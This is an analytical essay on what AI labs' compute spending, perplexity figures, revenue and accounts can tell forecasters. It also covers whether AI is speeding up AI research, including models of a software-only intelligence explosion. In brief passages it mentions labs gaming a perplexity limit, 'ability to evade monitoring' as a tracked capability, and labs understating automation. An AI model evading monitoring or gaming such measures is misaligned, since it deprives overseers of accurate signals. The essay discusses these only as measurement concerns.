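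The trend in compute used for final training runs would have misled forecasters in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, but most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and was not clearly better than its rivals. A forecaster looking at the compute behind the leading models would probably have expected progress to slow. Instead, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than it had before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

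Ranking labs by their spending is harder, because outside estimates of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's computing capacity overlap almost entirely, and a small advantage in efficiency could outweigh a real difference in compute. Mertens and colleagues' regression implies that OpenAI and Anthropic used compute about 10 and 9 times as efficiently as small developers did. But the standard errors are almost as large as the effects, so the estimates are too imprecise to determine which of the two was more efficient, and exact compute figures from both labs would not settle it.

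Spending figures are least useful for dating a breakthrough. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, argues that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Quarterly accounts are too coarse to reveal a jump like that in advance. Labs also pay for training months before a release, and they might spend heavily on an approach for a long time before someone gets it to work.

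### Perplexity as an alternative

A lab could avoid most of these conversions by publishing a measure of what its training achieved. OpenAI did this on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist released figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that all developers use the same measure. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

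Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next one. Repeating this for every token in a long text gives

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

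Researchers also call log-perplexity "pre-training loss", and lower values are better. A model that gave every correct token a 40% probability would have a log-perplexity of 0.92.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Using Raschka's calculation, this means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) adds that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

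In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

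OpenAI's spending figures would have been a poor guide to its progress in pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training, as measured by perplexity, barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. The company's research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. Perplexity would also have been a poor guide to the models' abilities, because they clearly became more capable in those years, mostly through post-training.

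Anthropic made this objection using its own data. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but pointed out that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The log-perplexities come from a Sina Finance article on Kaplan's post.

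| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their log-perplexity is almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, the score rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the loss hardly changed.

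The GPT-4.5 row is the most informative. The model predicted text better than o3 (lower perplexity) and probably took more compute to train, but it scored 12 points lower. Perplexity and training compute are both misleading guides to the score here because they mainly reflect pre-training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of models' improvement perplexity misses, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (95% range: 35% to 75%) therefore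 came from something other than better prediction of text. This fits Kaplan's objection, although the share could differ at the leading closed labs.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between labs because models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that recent models might do better on that sample simply because labs now train them on more code. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because his estimate barely changed when he measured perplexity on web text or a mixture of sources instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the labs.

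Labs would have more reason to game the measure if they or governments used it to set limits, as Pachocki proposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for such limits the following week. A lab could then train a model to have worse perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch obvious tricks but worry about subtler ones. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Besides loss, he would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

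For a forecaster, perplexity is a better measure of pre-training than spending. It reflects chip prices, utilisation and algorithmic efficiency, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

Compute figures would help most in explaining why a model improved, which perplexity can't show. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an unexciting explanation for the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss: OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and a large amount of spare compute within a few months. If so, part of the fall was a one-off catch-up and the new rate of improvement may not last. The rate could continue if better methods are now arriving much faster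 than before.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate these explanations. If the newest models used far more FLOP than their predecessors, much of the improvement could come from scale, but if they used only slightly more, most of it must come from better methods or data. Davidson, too, wants labs to publish data on algorithmic progress. With the FLOP and loss for each model, researchers could estimate efficiency at frontier scale, and a separate figure for reinforcement learning would cover the half of progress that perplexity doesn't seem to measure.

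## What does revenue compared with spending tell forecasters?

Revenue shows whether people find a model useful enough to pay for, which is closer to what many forecasters want to know than test results such as perplexity and benchmark scores. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic almost $10 billion a month by August 2026. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, or about a thousandth of the world economy.

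Revenue also helps determine how long a lab's spending on compute can keep growing. If revenue levelled off, that spending would probably slow too, though not immediately, because labs sign contracts well in advance.

Revenue is a seriously flawed measure of technical progress because it can grow either when models improve or when more people start using existing models. You and Bye expect that it would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow. Revenue can also jump when models become good enough for a new use. ChatGPT raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold, to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold the next year. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have caused a similar jump since late 2025.

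You and Bye also calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means that growth has to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

### How well has extrapolation worked?

In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each lab's run-rate revenue from the point where the lab first reported $1 billion. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year (90% range: 8 to 12) and OpenAI's 3.4-fold (3.3 to 3.6). The two trends were projected to cross in August 2026 (range: February 2026 to April 2027) at about $43 billion.

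The table applies Epoch AI's growth rates to each lab's run rate at the end of 2025, about $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic passed OpenAI in the spring, when Neowin reported Anthropic's run rate at $30 billion. That was several months earlier than the central estimate but within the range.

| Run-rate revenue | Trend | Reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about August 2026 | $43 billion | Over $40 billion |
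| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | $34 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $61 billion | $80 billion |

OpenAI's trend held almost exactly, while Anthropic's trend gave figures that were far too low. Epoch AI had also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. A forecaster who adjusted for that would have expected the two companies' trend lines to cross in December, which would have been a less accurate forecast.

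The date when Anthropic's revenue passes OpenAI's also depends on how the two labs count sales through cloud companies. Roughly 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these companies. If Anthropic had counted only 20% of that revenue, as OpenAI did with sales by Microsoft, its $30 billion run rate would have been about $20 billion, which is less than OpenAI's at the time.

Actual second-quarter revenue gives a clearer result. Forkast cites documents seen by Bloomberg that put Anthropic's revenue at $11.5 billion and OpenAI's at $6.7 billion. The same adjustment would lower Anthropic's figure to about $7.8 billion, still more than OpenAI's. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* confirms that this was the first quarter in which Anthropic's revenue was higher.

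The labs' own budgets were much too cautious. According to press reports, OpenAI planned for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026 and Anthropic planned for fourfold growth at most, which would have taken Anthropic to $36 billion by December. It passed $47 billion in May. An earlier projection, which The Information described as optimistic, put the two labs' combined revenue at $85 billion in 2027, but their combined run rate reached $105 billion in August 2026. A low budget is not necessarily a bad forecast, because a company that plans for too much revenue can run out of money.

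Outside forecasters also guessed too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the labs had reached $100 billion by July. Across all the AI forecasts he scored, experts also underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters did, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

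But not every forecast was too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast AI progress and found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Forecasters can also be accurate about benchmarks. In a survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%.

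Extrapolation has therefore done better than budgets or superforecasters, but only over a short period and for two companies. Those companies were also selected for success, since Epoch AI added a lab to its chart only once it had reached $1 billion. A trend based only on successful labs is little help in predicting how the next lab will do or when growth will slow.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams considers the cause the biggest open question about the company's finances, because demand for products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz suggested less worrying causes, including unpopular models, a strong release from OpenAI and a seasonal dip, and expected growth to pick up again.

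Monthly figures slightly support that expectation. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts July's $65 billion run rate to about $5.4 billion a month. If July brought in that much, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion, only 7% more. Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of October equals about $6.7 billion a month. But these run rates may cover different numbers of days, and Anthropic left its official October figure blank in the amended filing, so the recovery is far from certain.

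### Revenue per dollar of compute

Revenue per dollar of compute shows, at least roughly, whether a lab is getting closer to covering its costs, which revenue growth alone doesn't.

| Anthropic | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.09 |
| January to March 2025 | 0.40 |
| October to December 2025 | 0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | 2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | 1.72 |

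The long rise in Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute expense is too large to be an accounting effect. Between 2023 and 2025, its revenue grew more than 100-fold while its compute expense grew 17-fold. The ratio for all of 2025 was 0.63. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's 2025 compute bill at more than $15 billion, which implies a ratio of at most about 0.87.

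It would be easy to read the fall from 2.08 to 1.72 as a sign that the models had become less efficient or less valuable. But $5.0 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion went on the expensive short-term compute that Rijo reports. Anthropic didn't publish how much more this cost than capacity under multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost k times as much, the same machines at long-term prices would have given

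ratio = 17.0 / (4.9 + 5.0 / k).

| Short-term price compared with long-term | Ratio at long-term prices |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.72 |
| 1.25 times | 1.91 |
| 1.5 times | 2.07 |
| 2 times | 2.30 |

A price difference of about 50% would explain the whole fall if Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter. If it used some, the price difference would explain less of the fall.

The expensive purchases could even reflect strong demand. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers hitting usage limits and outages because Anthropic didn't have enough servers. A lab in that position can turn customers away or pay whatever spare capacity costs. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own as new data centres open, which would raise the ratio again without any change in the technology.

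Changes in prices and research budgets can also move the ratio. It would have been about 1.78 without the $600 million of price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, if usage had stayed the same. Harbor, the invented lab, brings in 83 cents of revenue per dollar spent on compute. If it halved its research compute, it would bring in $1.25 per dollar that year with the same models and customers, but it would have less to sell the year after.

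A ratio based only on the cost of serving customers would avoid the last problem. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue, hence the widely quoted 85% margin. Anthropic took in almost $7 in revenue per dollar of that cost, compared with $1.82 per dollar of all compute. At least $6.5 billion of its compute expense must have gone to research and other uses. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but that is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense for the period, so it probably includes researchers' pay.

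### Renting, leasing and reported profit

Anthropic's move from renting computing services to leasing equipment will make its profits harder to compare over time, as Strauss and O'Reilly warn. Suppose Harbor pays $1 billion a year for computing over five years. If it rents, the $1 billion is an operating expense each year. If it leases the machines, accountants may treat the lease as a purchase with borrowed money. In that case, assuming 6% interest, Harbor records equipment worth $4.2 billion and writes off a fifth of that each year. The rest of what it pays counts as interest, which operating profit leaves out.

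| Harbor's cost | Rent, each year | Lease, first year | Lease, fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expense | $1,000 million | $842 million | $842 million |
| Interest | None | $253 million | $57 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $1,095 million | $899 million |

Harbor pays the same cash for the same machines, but leasing raises its operating profit by $158 million a year. Its net profit is lower at first and higher later. If Harbor left interest out of its compute expense, its revenue per dollar of compute on these machines would also rise by 19%.

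The effect could be large at Anthropic. On the same assumptions, its $161 billion of leases with Broadcom would eventually move about $5 billion a year from operating expenses to interest. Forecasters comparing 2026 with later years should add the interest back to operating expenses, or compare cash payments instead.

### Do models pay back their cost?

Labs have to deduct most research spending in the year they spend it, but the resulting models earn revenue later. A lab that spends more on each new model therefore subtracts the cost of its next model from the income of an older, cheaper one.

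Suppose a lab spends $2 billion developing Model A in the first year. In the second year, A earns $6 billion and costs $2 billion to serve, while the lab spends $8 billion developing Model B. In the third year, B replaces A, earns $24 billion and costs $8 billion to serve.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −$2 billion | +$4 billion | – | +$2 billion |
| Model B | – | −$8 billion | +$16 billion | +$8 billion |
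| Whole company | −$2 billion | −$4 billion | +$16 billion | +$10 billion |

Both models pay back their cost, but the company reports growing losses for two years. Suppose instead that B earns only $9 billion and costs $3 billion to serve. It loses $2 billion over its life, but the accounts for the first two years are the same. An investor reading them at the end of the second year couldn't tell whether B would make or lose money.

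A company can also look healthy while its newest model is failing. If B had cost only $3 billion to develop, the lab would have made a $1 billion profit in the second year, even if nobody later bought B.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of this comparison. In the first half of 2026, its revenue minus its cost of revenue was $13.9 billion, which is more than its total spending of $12.7 billion in 2025, including the cost of serving that year's customers. The models it was selling came largely from research in 2025 and earlier, so that research seems to have been a good investment. But Anthropic developed some of those models in early 2026, and it also had to pay sales and office staff out of the $13.9 billion.

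OpenAI did worse on a similar test. Its revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, and it spent $8.0 billion on inference, including for free users. That left $5.1 billion, about what it spent on research compute in 2024, and it still had to pay staff and Microsoft's share of revenue.

Neither result shows whether current spending will pay off. If Kahn's $9.7 billion is Anthropic's whole research and development expense for the first half of 2026, it is more than three quarters of what the company spent on everything in 2025. Much of the revenue from that work won't arrive until 2027.

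Accounts for each model would help, but they could also make a lab's finances look better than they are. Customers may leave for a competitor as soon as a model falls behind, so a lab may have to pay for the next model just to keep the revenue it already has. Every model could then earn back its own cost without the company ever being able to stop spending on new ones.

To show whether its models earn back their cost, a lab would need to publish each model's development cost, and its revenue and serving cost for every quarter until the lab retires it. Even complete training costs would not answer the question without revenue for each model. If a lab considered these figures too sensitive, it could group models by the half-year of their release and compare each group's earnings with the research spending that preceded it.

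### How long can spending keep growing?

Whether labs can sustain the growth in compute spending that Epoch AI found, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, from their own sales depends on a simple relationship:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × revenue growth ÷ compute spending growth.

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $65 billion to $80 billion between July and October, a pace of about 2.3-fold a year. If revenue kept growing at that pace while compute spending quadrupled, revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to about $1.00 within a year, leaving nothing for staff. If revenue instead grew tenfold, as it did in 2025, with the same rise in compute spending, revenue per dollar of compute would rise to $4.30.

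Anthropic has enough cash to survive a year of the worse case. Fourfold growth implies a compute bill of about $100 billion from October 2026 to September 2027. Other costs, excluding the donation charge, would add about $23 billion at the third quarter's pace. Even if revenue stayed at $80 billion, the shortfall would be about $45 billion, well within the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in September. But in the second year the compute bill would be about $400 billion, and neither that money nor the $81.3 billion from the November share sale would come close to covering the shortfall.

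Anthropic's contracts don't require spending on that scale. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion is due in the first 12 months, and payments from then through 2030 average about $116 billion a year. If its spending kept growing fourfold, Anthropic would use up all the commitments through 2030 in less than two years. Either the company will sign many more contracts, as Mowshowitz expects, or its spending will grow much more slowly than it has.

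The total also includes commitments that may not go ahead. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion comes with termination rights or depends on conditions such as a partner obtaining financing or a regulator's approval. At the end of September, Anthropic had signed customer contracts for only $13.8 billion of revenue it had yet to earn, a fifth of what it owes over the next year.

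OpenAI depends more on investors. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $12.4 billion, and it planned to spend $50 billion on compute over the year. If it spread that spending evenly, it took in about 50 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Yicai cites market reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Labs can also borrow, often without putting the debt on their own books. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5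 billion. Broadcom's promise lowered the rate by at most that difference of 2.75 percentage points, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The near-term evidence for this is good, since lenders agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, which would cost almost $700 billion at the first deal's price of roughly $34 billion per gigawatt.

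But a supplier's guarantee depends on the supplier's own finances, and the largest technology companies are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI projected in June that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow too, but they would then compete with the labs for the same lenders.

The labs have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects this to continue in 2026. The five largest labs used about 38% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their share can grow at most 2.6-fold. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total supply.

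## Could lab accounts show that AI is speeding up AI research?

Once the largest labs can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their compute will grow more slowly. Progress could still speed up if AI systems took over researchers' work. A lab could run thousands of AI researchers at once, and the better methods they found would let the same chips run even more of them. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a lab already has more ideas than it can test, extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

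Which of these happens depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, and the labs have not published the figures economists need to estimate it well.

### When does compute become the bottleneck?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a lab's research with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

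research = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose Harbor, the invented lab, starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, and then adds AI researchers but no compute for experiments. The table shows its research output as a multiple of the starting level.

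| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, Harbor can at most double its research, however many AI researchers it adds. With an elasticity of 2, extra researchers largely make up for the missing compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

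The three cases look almost the same at first. Doubling the labour raises research by 33%, 41% or 46%, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. An early speed-up is therefore weak evidence about whether compute will become a bottleneck later.

The ceiling can also be high when the elasticity is below 1. At 0.9, with equal weights on compute and labour, Harbor could increase its research 512-fold. But the ceiling also depends on the weight on compute, which, for a lab that minimises its costs, equals compute's share of spending at the start. Harbor spends $8 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers. If nearly all of that compute goes to experiments, the weight is about 0.89, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.9 falls from 512 to about 2.9. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour would add only about 12%. So a lab's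 accounts could supply the weight, even if they left the elasticity unknown.

Whitfill and Wu then add the feedback from better methods to more AI labour:

improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × research^λ.

A is the quality of the lab's methods and θ is a scaling factor. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. AI labour grows in step with A, because better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. The number of chips stays fixed, so forecasters would call any runaway growth a software-only intelligence explosion.

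| Elasticity | Condition for runaway growth | If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so no |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8, so no |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so yes |

The same assumptions about ideas and duplication produce runaway growth only if the elasticity is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find the condition for runaway growth at an elasticity below 1 implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of humans could set off runaway growth without AI.

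Cunningham and colleagues consider three possible bottlenecks besides experiments: shortages of human labour, compute to run the AI researchers and compute for training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and models research as a set of interdependent tasks. In this model, tasks that only humans can do hold up the rest, although better AI reduces their number. A high elasticity between compute and labour would remove one obstacle to rapid acceleration but could leave the others in place.

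### One dataset, two answers

If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher. How much more reveals the elasticity:

ln(compute for experiments ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute).

If pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a lab with an elasticity of 1 would use ten times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would use about 380 times as much.

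Whitfill and Wu estimated this equation from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024. None of the labs had published all the data the equation requires, so many of the inputs are approximations.

| Figure needed | What Whitfill and Wu used |
|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Total headcount from a commercial database, including product and operations staff |
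| Pay | Financial statements for DeepMind and the early OpenAI; otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for the chips each lab was probably using |
| Compute for training runs | Epoch AI's estimates for released models |
| Compute for experiments | One third of training compute, for every lab and year |

The one-third ratio is the weakest input. It comes from a report by The Information that OpenAI spent $1 on research computing for every $3 on training in 2024. Outside estimates put the cost of experiments and other development work at about nine times that of final training runs at OpenAI that year, seven times at Z.ai and three to four times at MiniMax. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would change only the constant in the equation, not the estimated elasticity. But the differences between these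 labs make a fixed ratio hard to believe.

Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways. In their baseline, the input to research is compute. In the alternative, it is the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model, since findings from small models may not carry over to large ones. Harbor spends $0.5 billion on final training runs and $7.5 billion on other research compute, enough for 15 experiments as large as all its final runs together. If the next final runs cost $5 billion and the rest of the research budget doubles to $15 billion, Harbor can afford only three such experiments, even though it has more compute.

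The two approaches gave opposite results, as the estimated elasticities show.

| Data or method | Baseline | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

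By the baseline, labs can easily replace compute with labour, and a software-only explosion is at least possible. By the alternative, the elasticity is about zero, so extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute. (A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but all the negative estimates are statistically compatible with zero.)

Both results come from the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of compute fell steeply relative to pay, so the growing share is what one would expect if labs were replacing labour with something cheaper. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, and spending a growing share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that labs couldn't do without it.

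The evidence for easy substitution is weaker than it looks from the estimate of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could easily be 1. The same is true of the estimate from 2020 onwards, which has a standard error of 0.67. Labs also scaled up their training enormously over these years. If they did so because they had raised more money or found that larger models worked better, the baseline would wrongly attribute that growth to cheaper compute.

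A more basic problem with the near-zero estimates is that Whitfill and Wu assume compute for experiments is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimates badly wrong. Without independent evidence about how many experiments labs ran, their equation can test only whether labs employed fewer people when pay rose relative to compute prices, after allowing for the size of their training runs. Labs didn't, so the estimates came out near zero.

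Labs could fill these gaps with a few yearly figures:

- chip-hours spent on experiments, separate from final training runs
- the typical size of an experiment compared with the final run
- the number of research staff and their pay, including shares
- the price the lab actually paid per chip-hour

The size of labs' experiments would be the most useful evidence for choosing between the two approaches. The baseline is closer to the truth if labs kept making useful discoveries with small experiments while their final runs grew a thousandfold, and the alternative is closer if experiments had to grow as fast as the final runs.

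Figures from before 2025 would be the easiest to interpret. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no meaningful research in that period, so labour means only people. For later years, an economist would have to count AI agents as labour too, which would mean separating the compute that runs the agents from the compute that tests their ideas. Older figures are also less likely to help a competitor.

### What would a rising capital share mean?

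Some signs of automation could appear in a lab's records even if the elasticity remained unknown. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Three come from the accounts or other routine company records. A fourth, on how researchers spend their time, would help to interpret them.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | How easy to collect | Commercial sensitivity |
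|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Rises | Easy | Moderate |
| Division of compute between uses | More goes to internal inference | Fairly easy | High |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people, or wider gaps between them | Fairly easy | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking of AI work | Moderately hard | Low to moderate |

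Internal inference means running finished models for the lab's own use, for example as coding and research agents. Chan and colleagues expect the capital share, the fraction of research and development spending that goes to compute, to rise as AI takes over work done by people. They think this share is easy to calculate because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's capital share only roughly. If Kahn's $9.7 billion is the company's whole research and development expense for the first half of 2026, and if all the compute outside its cost of revenue went to research, the share was between 67% and 92%. The range is wide because the cost of revenue may include things other than compute. Outsiders could therefore miss a large shift towards automation.

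Even an exact figure would be ambiguous. Suppose Harbor's research compute costs double to $16 billion while pay stays the same, raising its capital share from 89% to 94%. The table compares three possible reasons for the increase.

| | Starting point | AI agents take over research work | Chips become more expensive | Training runs and experiments get larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 89% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
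| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $2 | $4 | $2 |
| Chip-hours | 4 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Internal inference, share of chip-hours | 10% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| Compute per experiment | – | Unchanged | Unchanged | About double |
| Researchers' time | Mostly coding and experiments | Mostly directing and checking AI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Price changes of this kind do happen. Rijo reports that Anthropic used expensive short-term compute, and any of it that went to research would have raised the company's capital share even without automation.

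Chip-hours would distinguish a rise in prices from a rise in computing. The amount of internal inference and the compute per experiment would then show where the extra computing went. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing internal inference with the compute used to serve customers, because company growth alone may raise both. Labs would also need to report separately the internal inference they use to generate training data. Records of staff time would help too, because if agents are doing researchers' work, researchers should spend less time coding and running experiments, and more time directing the agents and checking the results.

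A steady capital share would not rule out automation. AI can make the remaining human work more valuable before it replaces that work, so a lab might hire more researchers or pay them more. More efficient methods could also reduce the compute a lab needs. When the share is already near 90%, doubling compute costs raises it by only five percentage points. The ratio of compute to pay, which rises from 8 to 16 in Harbor's case, shows the change more clearly.

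AI could also do almost all of a lab's research without speeding up progress much, if one remaining human task, such as choosing the research direction, held up the rest. Automating that task might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Chan and colleagues warn that most of their measures show automation only after it has happened. Labs would also collect most of the figures themselves, and might understate automation if they feared government intervention.

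### What METR found inside Anthropic

The research group METR examined much more than accounts when its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

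METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this figure.

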